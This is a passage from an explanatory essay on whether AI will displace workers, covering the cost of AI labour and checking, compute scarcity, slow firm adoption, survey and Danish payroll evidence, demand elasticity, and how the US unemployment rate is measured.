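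Another reader, Mira, raises a problem that matters more for employment. Benchmarks measure the price of getting an answer, but a firm also pays for retries, software and the person who approves the result. Mira expects the full price of dependable work to fall much more slowly than the price of an answer. The break-even rule supports this. If an attempt costs $50 and a check costs $20, the firm pays $70. If the price of AI falls 13-fold, the attempt costs about $4 and the firm pays about $24, roughly a third of the original total. Another 13-fold fall would lower the total by only 15 percent more, to just over $20. After that, cheaper models would lower the total by almost nothing unless they also made checking cheaper.

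High prices can still delay displacement when an ability is new. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives the hypothetical example of the first AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model, at a cost of $50,000. If prices fell tenfold a year, the same work would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If a programmer would do it for $8,000, the programmer keeps the work in the first year and may lose it in the second, even though the AI's ability has not changed. Epoch AI cautions that the price decline may slow, because a model probably can't shrink indefinitely and keep the same abilities.

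### Why firms may stop short of full automation

The best-known estimate of how much cost limits automation comes from computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Svanberg, Li and colleagues found in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024) that only about 23 percent of the wages paid for vision tasks that AI could do went to tasks that would be cheaper to automate than to have workers do. The estimate is now out of date because it describes systems that a firm had to build or adapt for itself, before general-purpose models could read images well.

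Some of the same researchers have since replaced the yes-or-no question with one of degree. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model a firm that chooses how accurate a system to pay for. They studied 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations, asked 3,778 workers and other experts how accurate each task had to be, and estimated from experiments how much data and computing a model needs to reach each level of accuracy. They measured how much labour a system would save by how much uncertainty it left for the worker to resolve.

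They found that improving accuracy gets disproportionately expensive when accuracy is already high, so it often pays to automate most of a task and leave the difficult cases to a person. For a single firm, the vision tasks worth automating made up about 11 percent of the pay for all vision tasks, mostly through partial automation. That share rose sharply when many firms shared one system. The newer method allows for partial automation and measures costs differently, so the drop from the earlier estimate of 23 percent doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive.

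A made-up example shows why sharing matters so much. Suppose a task costs each firm $100,000 a year in wages, and a system saves labour in proportion to its accuracy. The system costs $10,000 a year at 80 percent accuracy, $40,000 at 95 percent, and $150,000 at 99.9 percent. The table gives each firm's net saving.

| Accuracy | One firm pays | Ten firms share | A thousand firms share |
|---|---|---|---|
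| 80 percent | $70,000 | $79,000 | $79,990 |
| 95 percent | $55,000 | $91,000 | $94,960 |
| 99.9 percent | lose $50,100 | $84,900 | $99,750 |

A single firm would choose a system that automates 80 percent of the task and keep a worker for the rest. Ten firms together would choose one that automates 95 percent, and a thousand together would automate almost all of it.

Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI already spread the cost of a model over millions of users, so language models are closer to the right-hand column than a factory's own inspection camera is. Li and colleagues expect their reasoning to apply to language models too, but they calibrated it only on vision. A firm can't easily share the cost of fitting a model to its own files, customers and habits. In the case of the biologist at Patel's dinner, each laboratory would have to pay to adapt a model to its own slides.

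### Money, time and practice

An AI can be efficient with money, time, or the number of actions and examples it needs to learn something. Improving one kind of efficiency often worsens another. OpenAI offers Astra at up to twice the normal speed for twice the price, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast, also for twice the price.

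ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency in actions. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quotes in its announcement, says Astra did better than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. The measure doesn't count the reasoning between actions, so a model could take very few actions and still use a great deal of computing. That would be a good trade for a laboratory experiment in which each trial costs thousands of dollars, but a poor one for sorting photographs, where mistakes cost little.

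Cost is a bad fit for a cognitive definition of AGI because it can change without affecting what a model can understand or do. If a machine had to be cheaper than people to count as AGI, OpenAI could make a model qualify by cutting its price, and a rise in the cost of electricity could make it stop qualifying. A model that cost $15 an hour to run might be AGI in Zurich but not in Dhaka, where wages are lower.

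Learning from few examples has a much stronger case than cost for being part of the definition of AGI. We call people quick learners because they need few examples, and that number doesn't depend on wages or chip prices, so ARC Prize can reasonably require an AGI to learn as efficiently as a human. It is less clear whether the definition should include speed. A mind that ran at half our speed would still be a mind, but a machine that took a week over each sentence couldn't hold a conversation, which is an ordinary human ability. Some tasks therefore require a minimum speed, and a definition that covers those tasks doesn't need a separate rule about time.

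A cognitive definition of AGI still needs some limit on computing resources. With unlimited computing, a program could find any short proof by trying every possible string of symbols, and few people would call that intelligence. The limit could be loose, such as requiring that the program run on computers that exist, and setting it doesn't require comparing the program's cost with a worker's salary.

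An economic definition of AGI, by contrast, can sensibly include price because it is about paid work. Adding "and more cheaply" to the definition makes steady employment stronger evidence against AGI. But steady employment can then no longer show that a machine lacks some human ability, because the machine might be able to do the work but cost more than a person.

### When computing power is scarce

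Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI treats price and ability separately. Any kind of work can come from people or from computers:

work done = human labour + computing used ÷ α

Here α is the amount of computing needed to replace one unit of human work. If α is infinite, no computer can do the work. AGI in Restrepo's sense makes α finite for every kind of work, but α may still be too high for replacing people to be worthwhile.

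Once AI can do a worker's job, her pay can't stay above the cost of the computing that would replace her. Suppose it takes ten hours on a chip to do what a translator does in an hour, and chip time costs $3 an hour. The most she can charge is $30 an hour. If drug companies and banks want the same chips and bid the price up to $6, her limit rises to $60. If chips are scarce enough, she might earn $40 an hour both before and after AI learns to translate perfectly. If chips become cheap, she may keep her job but lose most of her pay, a form of displacement that doesn't appear in layoff counts.

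Today's token prices may be a poor guide to the cost of replacing millions of people, because firms currently buy relatively little AI labour. If they all tried to replace their staff at once, they would compete for the same chips, and prices would rise until many of them decided against it.

Restrepo describes two paths to an economy with AGI. If computing is the scarce factor, AI takes over work gradually, starting with whatever needs the least computing, and wages change smoothly. If methods for automating work are the scarce factor and computing is plentiful, firms automate each kind of work as soon as AI can do it, and some workers' pay drops suddenly. A price of $6 an hour suggests that written work is closer to the second path, since AI's mistakes are a bigger obstacle there than its price. Restrepo concludes that on either path, labour's share of national income eventually approaches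 zero, although total wages end up no lower than before AGI. Restrepo's reasoning is that workers as a group could always keep producing as they did without AGI, so an efficient market must pay them at least that much in total. This argument may fail if workers also need land or energy that AI companies can outbid them for.

The model has no checking costs or failed attempts. In the break-even rule, this means that *p* is 1 and *r* is zero, so the only remaining condition is that *a* is less than *h*. The model also assumes that computing grows without limit.

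#### How many workers could today's computers replace?

Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By these estimates, the world's computers are equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Computers can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so they would be equivalent to about 4,000 to 420,000 workers.

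Restrepo's estimate of the world's computing is out of date. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, one of several makers of AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips in the third quarter of 2026. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so those shipments come to about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second, twice Restrepo's figure for the whole world. There is also no particular reason to think that an AI needs the same amount of computing as a brain, since it may need far less for some tasks, such as arithmetic, and far more for others, such as folding laundry.

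Spending gives another rough estimate of how much human work AI could do. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic is spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. Suppose, purely hypothetically, that all of it went to AI workers at Astra's $6 an hour, and that each did as much in an hour as a person. Each would cost $12,000 for a 2,000-hour working year, so the money would pay for 3.3 million of them, about 2 percent of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States. If it took 20 agents to do one person's work, the money would cover the work of only about 170,000 people.

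Much of Anthropic's computing goes into training new models, and the $6 is what customers pay, not what an hour of computing costs the seller. Other companies also have a lot of computing. But even if the true total were ten times higher, the more pessimistic assumption would give fewer than 2 million workers. A shortage of chips could therefore prevent broad displacement for a while, even if the models were good enough to cause it. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

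The shortage might not protect workers for long. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 3.3 million hypothetical workers would grow to 160 million in about two and a half years, and 170,000 would reach the same number in about four and a half. More efficient models would shorten these times, while delays in building chip factories or power stations would lengthen them.

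### An AGI that costs more than people

If an AI system could do every paid job as well as a good professional, without supervision, for $1,000 an hour, almost everyone would call it AGI, except people whose definition requires AGI to be cheaper than a worker. But it would displace almost nobody, because very few people cost their employers that much. Customers would use it for work that people can't do at all or can't do fast enough, such as closing a dangerous security hole overnight.

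In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, the chance of seeing no broad displacement would then be about 0.95 whether or not the system existed. Someone who gave even odds that it existed should still give even odds after reading the jobs report.

Astra costs $6 an hour, which is already less than almost any office worker in a rich country, so people who think it is AGI can't explain steady employment by the price of its tokens. They would have to point to the cost of checking its work, the number of agents it takes to match a person, or the slowness of firms to adopt it. A hypothetical AGI that cost about $1,000 an hour might not stay that expensive. If its price fell 13-fold a year, it would cost $77 an hour after one year and about $6 after two.

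## How firms adopt AI and how demand for labour responds

A company may take years to start using an available AI that does good work for less than an employee costs. Even after most companies have adopted it, employment may not fall, because people buy more of a product when its price falls. Anyone who thinks AGI can coexist with full employment probably relies on at least one of these ideas. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, traces the wider disagreement about AI and jobs to the same two issues: how much the barriers to adoption matter, and how strongly and quickly AI will create new work.

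### Why factories were slow to electrify

The electric motor is the best-known example of slow adoption. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David pointed out that electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost twenty years after the first central power stations opened. Their share didn't reach half until about 1920.

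A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove the machines through belts and long shafts under the ceilings. Owners packed the machines into tall buildings to keep them close to the engine. The first owners to electrify often just replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor, because engineers could then arrange the machines on one floor in the order of the work, and one machine could stop without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and few owners would abandon a factory that still made money.

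*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau study, suggests that many firms have so far given employees AI tools without otherwise changing how they work. Among firms that use AI, 57 percent apply it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT, and 66 percent use it only to help people with their tasks. Firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in changing their operations to accommodate it, were more likely to report job cuts. After accounting for these two factors, the study found no link between job cuts and employees' use of AI for their own tasks. Job losses may therefore depend on reorganisation, which takes longer than buying AI subscriptions.

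Offices should still be quicker to reorganise than factories were when they switched to electricity, because firms don't have to remove drive shafts or wait for steam engines to wear out.

### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor think AI will transform the economy, but *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their argument, quotes them as expecting the effects to be "slow (on the timescale of decades)". In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates stages that people tend to run together. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model, and companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. A few people then use the product, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves, and much later everyone else changes how they work to take advantage of it. He warns of a "big gap between models and products" and argues that evaluating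 a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. On this account, a benchmark score is evidence about the first stage, while broad displacement could only come near the end of the last.

Patel dismisses such explanations as "cope", but he is partly describing something different: a worker, rather than the tool Narayanan and Kapoor describe, which people have to learn to use. We can judge between them by asking which of the delays would remain if AI behaved like a skilled hire.

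| Source of delay | With today's AI | With an AI that behaved like a skilled hire |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Engineers connect the model to old software | It would use the same screens as everyone else |
| Context | Staff learn to write instructions and supply background | It would read the files and ask questions |
| Confidential data | Lawyers and security teams decide what the model may see | Much the same |
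| Liability | The firm answers for errors it can't easily predict | Much the same until the AI had a long record |
| Regulation | The law reserves some decisions and signatures for people | The same until the law changed |
| Reorganisation | Managers redesign work around what the model can do | Unnecessary at first, but necessary for the largest gains |
| Existing staff | Employers avoid layoffs and wait for people to leave | The same |

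Patel is right about integration and context. If a firm needs six months of engineering before a model can process its invoices, the model lacks something that an ordinary accounts clerk has. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 750 executives, partly supports him. It found that the obstacles to adoption included a lack of training, doubts about whether the technology was mature, and privacy. The first two concern the AI's ability, since firms don't usually have to train their staff to use a new colleague, and executives who doubt that the technology is mature doubt what it can do. But privacy would remain a problem however able the AI was.

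Data on OpenAI's business customers also fit the idea that firms have to prepare for AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT Enterprise, found that early adopters had previously invested more in intangible assets and organisational capabilities. Firms shouldn't need this much preparation for a good new employee, though the early adopters may simply be well-run firms that take up all new technology early.

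Liability could slow the adoption of an AGI more than it slows the hiring of a person. An accountant who misreads a tax rule gets it wrong only for her own clients, but if a model misreads the rule, ten thousand copies of it can make the same mistake in the same week. An insurer might reasonably want a long trial even for an AI with a better record than the average accountant.

Patel's comparison with hiring is weakest for existing staff, because filling a vacancy is easier than replacing people who already work at a firm. Suppose a department needs 40 percent fewer people, but the firm doesn't want to lay anyone off. This displacement would take a little over three years if 15 percent of the staff left each year and the firm replaced none of them, and almost five years if only 10 percent left.

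Firms are also slow to replace their staff with other people. The freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index earned roughly $17 an hour on a typical project, and many companies pay their own employees several times as much for similar digital work. These freelancers have general intelligence, but companies keep their employees because they trust them and because explaining everything to an outsider takes effort. Some of these reasons could also delay the adoption of an AGI for a while, but less than Patel's critics might hope, because an AGI would need less explaining and, unlike good freelancers, wouldn't be in short supply.

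#### Software adopted AI quickly

Slow adoption explains much less about why AI has not replaced workers in software. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor chose the profession as a test case because AI's capabilities are most advanced there and adoption has been exceptionally rapid. They still conclude that AI will not replace software engineers.

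*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding assistants and agents. Programmers produced more code, but the gains didn't fully carry over to finished software or to employment. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Human attention was also scarce at the company that He and colleagues studied, but the company responded with more approvals and fewer written comments.

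So an industry that adopted AI quickly still needed people because AI could not do all of the work. This supports Patel's diagnosis, since it suggests that better models would reduce the need for people more than faster adoption would. But that industry has technically skilled customers, few licensing rules and automated tests, so it is a poor guide to how fast hospitals or banks will adopt AI.

### How many firms use AI

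The US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 percent said so, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and that change alone raised the figure to about 18 percent.

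The newer series has risen steadily. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 17.3 percent of firms used AI in mid-November 2025 and 24.6 percent in early October 2026. The Bureau then changed the wording again because an executive order required it to call AI "Super Intelligence". The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name seems to have confused few respondents. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) averages six surveys up to early October and finds that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 23 percent of firms with fewer than ten.

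Firms have predicted their own adoption well. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the actual rate at the end of June was in line with this. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it six months later, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The result for November was slightly higher.

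Other sources give very different figures for AI adoption in the United States. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) uses payment data from Ramp, a corporate card provider, and finds that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, cites a World Bank figure of 42.7 percent. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 78 percent from a survey of executives.

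| What counts as adoption | Share of US firms |
|---|---|
| Used AI in any business function in the last two weeks (November 2026) | 25.0 percent |
| Uses some form of AI (2025–26) | 42.7 percent |
| Paid for an AI product or service (September 2026) | More than half |
| Currently uses any of several AI technologies, weighted by employment (November 2025) | 78 percent |

Weighting accounts for part of the difference. In the Census Bureau's winter data, 18 percent of firms used AI, but these firms employed 32 percent of workers. The executives could also count robotics and image processing as AI, and could include use from more than two weeks earlier. Ramp's data cover its own customers, who may be more interested in new software than most firms. Employment-weighted figures matter more for broad displacement because one large firm can displace more workers than many small ones.

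A firm counts as an adopter under all these measures even if it only uses AI to write an occasional advertisement. Workers' answers suggest that use is still limited. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that people use generative AI across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them, fewer than half of workers do. If two people do nearly the same job and only one uses AI, the model's lack of ability probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

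### What employers say has happened

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their own firms between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four surveys, which helped them recruit real executives. Answers to the surveys' regular questions have tracked national output and employment well. Overall, 69 percent of firms used AI, and the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

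More than 90 percent of respondents said AI had had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent said the same of productivity, measured as sales per employee. These are shares of all firms in the survey, including those that don't use AI. Even if every firm that reported an effect on employment used AI, about 85 percent or more of AI users must have reported none. In the abstract of the paper's first version, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that over 80 percent of firms reported no impact on either employment or productivity. The two versions are compatible because some firms could have reported an effect on employment or productivity but not both.

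The average effect on employment was close to zero, ranging from −0.14 percent in Britain to +0.32 percent in Australia. These averages are rough because the executives chose from five broad categories, and the researchers assigned a number to each. For example, a firm that had cut a fifth of its staff would count as having cut 7.5 percent.

The Census Bureau got similar answers. In its survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3 percent of respondents said AI had increased their total employment over the last six months, 2.0 percent said AI had reduced it, and 95.7 percent reported no change. Two years earlier, 5.4 percent had reported an increase or a decrease. Tabarrok presents these as shares of firms, but only about 5 percent of firms used AI at the time of the earlier survey, so the Bureau may have asked only firms that used AI.

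#### What they expect next

The executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7 percent over the next three years, or about 1.75 million jobs in the four countries. American executives expected a 1.2 percent fall, while American employees expected a 0.5 percent rise. In a smaller British sample, executives who expected cuts thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. These forecasts don't cover firms that don't exist yet or jobs that might appear elsewhere as people spend the money AI saves them.

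Executives know their own plans, but their forecasts are far from exact. In one of the national panels, firms that expected one percentage point more employment growth than others typically got only about half a point more. British executives raised their forecast of how much AI would reduce employment over three years from 0.8 percent in early 2025 to 1.4 percent less than a year later. They expected the largest cuts in shops, wholesalers, hotels and restaurants, which are not where language models are strongest, so some may have been thinking of self-checkouts and robots.

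Few of these people can have been planning for AGI, since a manager who expected a machine that could do nearly every office job by 2028 would presumably forecast more than a 1 percent change in staff. Their answers also predate the best models of 2026. A revised version of the paper from October, which Orrell summarises, still reports almost no net effect on employment over the previous three years. It also reports that a sample of American firms expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI this year. If a worker costs $80,000 a year to employ, that would equal 2.5 percent of the cost.

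#### Payroll records from Denmark

Employers may not notice an effect that comes from jobs they never advertised, so Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (*AI Adoption and Firm Size*, 2026) used Danish records of every wage payment. They identified firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend.

Two years later, employment at the adopters was 6 percent further below its earlier trend than at other firms, and by late 2025 the gap was 11 percent. The gap came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which reduced hiring rather than laying people off. In occupations highly exposed to AI, employment was 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other occupations. Wages didn't change.

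This is much stronger evidence of displacement than the executives' answers, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the whole gap. Firms that adopted AI in 2023 may have differed from others in ways that weren't visible in their earlier growth. The effect was too small to appear in Denmark's total employment, because the shrinking adopters employ few people. Industries highly exposed to AI lost jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to adoption.

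### Ten weeks is not long enough

GPT-6 Astra had been public for only about ten weeks when the US government gathered the November jobs data. If the 6 percent gap in the Danish results had opened evenly over two years, it would have been about 0.6 percent after ten weeks. At that pace, more than 99 percent of the jobs would still have existed in November, even if every American employer had adopted Astra on the day of its release.

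A better model might lead to faster job cuts than the models of 2023 did. But ten weeks is shorter than many firms' budget cycles, and a worker given three months' notice on the day of Astra's release would still have been employed when they ended. The November figures are better evidence about models that firms have had for two or three years, and few people claim those models were AGI.

### When cheaper work finds more buyers

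Once firms do adopt AI, the effect on jobs depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. The elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Suppose that AI raises output per worker by a factor of *A*, that labour is an industry's only cost, and that prices follow costs. The price falls to 1/*A* of its old level. If the elasticity is constant, customers then buy *A*ᵉ times as much. Each worker also produces *A* times as much, so employment changes by a factor of:

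Aᵉ ÷ A = Aᵉ⁻¹

If output per worker doubles and *e* is 0.5, employment falls by about 29 percent, to 2⁻⁰·⁵ (about 0.71) of its original level.

| Elasticity of demand | Output per worker doubles | Output per worker rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | employment falls 29 percent | employment falls 68 percent |
| 1 | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | employment rises 41 percent | employment rises 216 percent |

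The same AI could therefore eliminate most jobs in one profession and create jobs in another. People might not want many more tax returns however cheap they became, but they might want much more software.

The simple formula overstates employment in most industries, because labour is seldom the only cost. Suppose labour makes up half the cost of a product and AI doubles output per worker. The total cost then falls by only a quarter. If prices fall by the same proportion and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, customers buy about 54 percent more, but each unit takes half as much labour, so employment falls by 23 percent. The elasticity would have to be about 2.4 to keep employment where it was. If firms keep the savings as profit instead of lowering prices, customers have no reason to buy more.

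A firm can also grow while its industry shrinks, by taking customers from its rivals. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organisations, lists a study of French firms from 2018 to 2020 in which AI adoption was associated with higher employment and sales. Part of that gain could have come from competitors that were slower to adopt. The French firms also used older kinds of AI, which may be why the result differs from the Danish one.

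More fundamentally, the formula assumes that each unit of output still needs some human work. At an elasticity of 1.5, a ten-thousandfold rise in output per worker would mean a hundred times as many workers. But if AI needs no human help, the industry needs no workers, whatever the elasticity. Growing demand can therefore explain why jobs survive alongside a very capable assistant much better than it can explain why they would survive alongside an AGI that could do the whole job for less.

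### Radiologists after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because he thought it obvious that AI would soon outdo them. The magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic in the US now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since withdrawn the forecast.

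Radiology is weaker evidence than people often suggest that cheaper work creates more demand. If AI let each radiologist read 20 percent more scans, the 55 percent larger staff at one famous hospital could read 86 percent more. Lower costs alone would produce that rise only if the elasticity of demand were about 3.4, and patients with insurance seldom see what a reading costs. Other causes, such as an ageing population or the hospital's own growth, probably matter more. The hospital also may not be typical of the profession.

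The case is better evidence that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis, so they could still have plenty to do even if a model outperformed them on a set of scans. Hinton inferred the loss of a profession from progress on one of its tasks, which is the same mistake as inferring displacement from a benchmark. His error doesn't show that radiologists would keep their jobs if AI could do the other tasks too.

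### New work for displaced workers

Even if an occupation shrinks, the people who leave it may find other work. In *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history,' a16z says*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes an essay by David George of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). George accuses pessimists of the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. When machines make one thing cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and somebody has to produce those.

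George gives two impressive examples of new jobs replacing old ones. Farm machinery eliminated jobs equal to roughly a third of US employment in the early twentieth century, while farm output nearly tripled, and the workers moved to factories, offices and hospitals. After the spreadsheet arrived, the country lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Andreessen Horowitz has an interest in reassuring people because, as Lichtenberg points out, it has invested billions in AI companies, but that doesn't make the history wrong. However, totals like these don't show whether the bookkeepers became analysts, and a 55-year-old bookkeeper who lost her job may not have benefited if the new jobs went to young finance graduates.

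In these examples, the displaced workers also moved to tasks that the machine couldn't do. A farmhand could move to a factory because a tractor can't work on an assembly line, and a spreadsheet couldn't decide which company to buy. But an AGI that can do almost any cognitive task could also do most of the new office jobs that its savings create. The economist Anton Korinek, whom Lichtenberg quotes as a critic of this optimism, says that if AGI succeeds, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy".

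Some work would remain for people. Robots may lag behind language models, so the new jobs might be in construction or nursing, and people may prefer a human therapist or violinist even when a machine is as good. If computing is scarce, it may also make sense to leave people some tasks that AI could do, as in Restrepo's model. The delays in adoption would protect new occupations as well as old ones, but perhaps only briefly. If retraining takes two years and firms hand a new kind of work to AI five years after it appears, a worker who starts retraining immediately gets three years in the job before having to retrain again.

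The creation of new work is therefore a good reason to expect high employment while AI lacks important abilities. It becomes less convincing as AI gains those abilities, especially if this happens faster than people can change occupations.

### Dario Amodei's changing emphasis

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has taken both sides of this argument. According to Lichtenberg, Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and sharply raise unemployment. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI was becoming a "general labor substitute for humans", which would displace less skilled workers first and then more skilled ones.

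By May 2026 he sounded more hopeful. He said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job", and that tenth expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. He was invoking the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of something in total when it becomes cheaper or more efficient to use. In June he was gloomier again, suggesting that significant and lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology itself". He called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

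Amodei's May remark depends on an assumption about demand. If everyone becomes ten times as productive and keeps their job, customers must buy ten times as much. Under the simple formula, that happens only if the elasticity of demand is at least 1. At 0.5, about two-thirds of workers would lose their jobs, which is worse than he warned a year earlier. He could therefore have held the same view of the technology in both years and reached opposite conclusions about jobs by changing his assumption about demand.

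His statements also differ on whether people will have anything left to do. The hopeful version holds only if people keep doing the last tenth of the job, but a general substitute for labour would do that tenth too. The statements could describe successive stages, in which AI first multiplies what workers produce and later replaces them. But the first stage might be short. Lichtenberg notes that markets and workers need time to adjust before cheaper work can create enough new demand, and Amodei has repeatedly said AI is moving faster than any earlier technology of its kind.

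## What the unemployment rate can and cannot show

Even if employers already want less human labour because of AI, the unemployment rate may not have risen. It measures only the share of the labour force (people who are working or looking for work) that has no job. A displaced worker who retires early isn't counted as unemployed, and one who soon finds another job is counted only briefly.

### Who counts as unemployed

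The US unemployment rate comes from a survey, not from records of layoffs or benefit claims. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* explains that interviewers contact about 60,000 households a month and ask what each person aged 16 or over did in a particular week, usually the one that includes the 12th. Interviewers never ask whether someone is unemployed; the Bureau works that out from the answers.

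People count as employed if they did even an hour of paid work that week. They count as unemployed if they had no work, could have started a job, and had actively looked for one in the previous four weeks. People waiting for an employer to recall them from a temporary layoff also count as unemployed. The labour force is the employed and the unemployed combined, and the unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is unemployed.

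Sending an application counts as looking for work, but reading job advertisements or taking a training course doesn't. Suppose a graphic designer loses her job to AI. If she applies for other jobs, she is unemployed. If she enrols on a nursing course and stops applying, she leaves the labour force, and if she delivers parcels for three hours a week, she is employed. In these last two cases, her job loss doesn't add to the number of unemployed.

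The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows how many people fall outside the main count. In October, 7.1 million people were unemployed, and another 6.0 million wanted a job but had not looked recently or could not start one. Of those 6.0 million, 448,000 were "discouraged workers", who had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them. Another 4.8 million people worked part time but wanted full-time work. The broadest official measure, U-6, includes these part-timers and anyone available for work who had looked in the past year. U-6 was 7.9 percent in October, the same as in June, so it shows no hidden surge in joblessness over those months.

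### How large a change the survey can detect

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates unemployment from a sample, so it gives a 90 percent chance that its count of unemployed people is within about 300,000 of the figure a full census would find. According to the Bureau's *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*, the rate would have had to change by 0.21 percentage points in September 2025 for statisticians to be reasonably confident that the change wasn't due to chance. Only two monthly changes between January 2024 and March 2026 passed this test.

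The fall in the unemployment rate in November 2026 was too small to distinguish from sampling error. Berger (2026) calculates in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that the rate fell by 0.11 percentage points to 4.03 percent. The fall over the whole year is more convincing. Carbonaro (2026) reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* that the rate was 4.5 percent a year earlier and that the number of unemployed people has since dropped from 7.8 million to 6.9 million. That drop of 900,000 exceeds the margin of error, which would be only about 420,000 even if the errors in the two counts were independent.

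### Layoffs, hiring and the steady rate

People move into and out of unemployment all the time, so the rate depends on the speed of both movements. Let *s* be the share of employed people who become unemployed each month (the separation rate), and *f* the share of unemployed people who find work (the job-finding rate). Unemployment is steady when the two flows are equal:

s × employed = f × unemployed

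If we ignore people who enter or leave the labour force, this gives:

steady unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

The table uses made-up values to show how layoffs and hiring affect the rate.

| Situation | Separation rate | Job-finding rate | Steady unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 percent | 24 percent | 4.0 percent |
| Half as many separations again | 1.5 percent | 24 percent | 5.9 percent |
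| A third less job-finding | 1 percent | 16 percent | 5.9 percent |
| Both rates halve | 0.5 percent | 12 percent | 4.0 percent |

AI could therefore raise the unemployment rate without causing any layoffs, if it made firms hire less. But in the last row, hiring slows and the rate doesn't change, because people also lose or leave their jobs less often. The average job search takes about eight months instead of four, which would be very hard on new graduates even though people with jobs might not notice.

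The American labour market somewhat resembles the last row. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Rainey (2026) reports that the economist Heather Long describes it as "low hire, low fire". In November, 28 percent of unemployed people had been without work for at least 27 weeks. In *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Laura Ullrich of the job site Indeed calls this the highest share outside a recession since 1950.

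Berger thinks people misread that figure. Nearly all of the past year's fall in unemployment was among people who had been looking for 14 weeks or less, while the number who had been looking for longer hardly changed. If 2 million of 8 million unemployed people have been looking for a long time, and 1 million of the others find work, the long-term share rises from 25 to 29 percent even though nobody's search has got longer. He is right that the share alone doesn't show a worsening market, but it isn't encouraging that the number of long searches hardly changed while unemployment fell.

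### How the economy lost jobs and unemployment fell

In the November report, the unemployment rate fell even though payrolls fell by 6,000. Economists had expected payrolls to rise by about 90,000.

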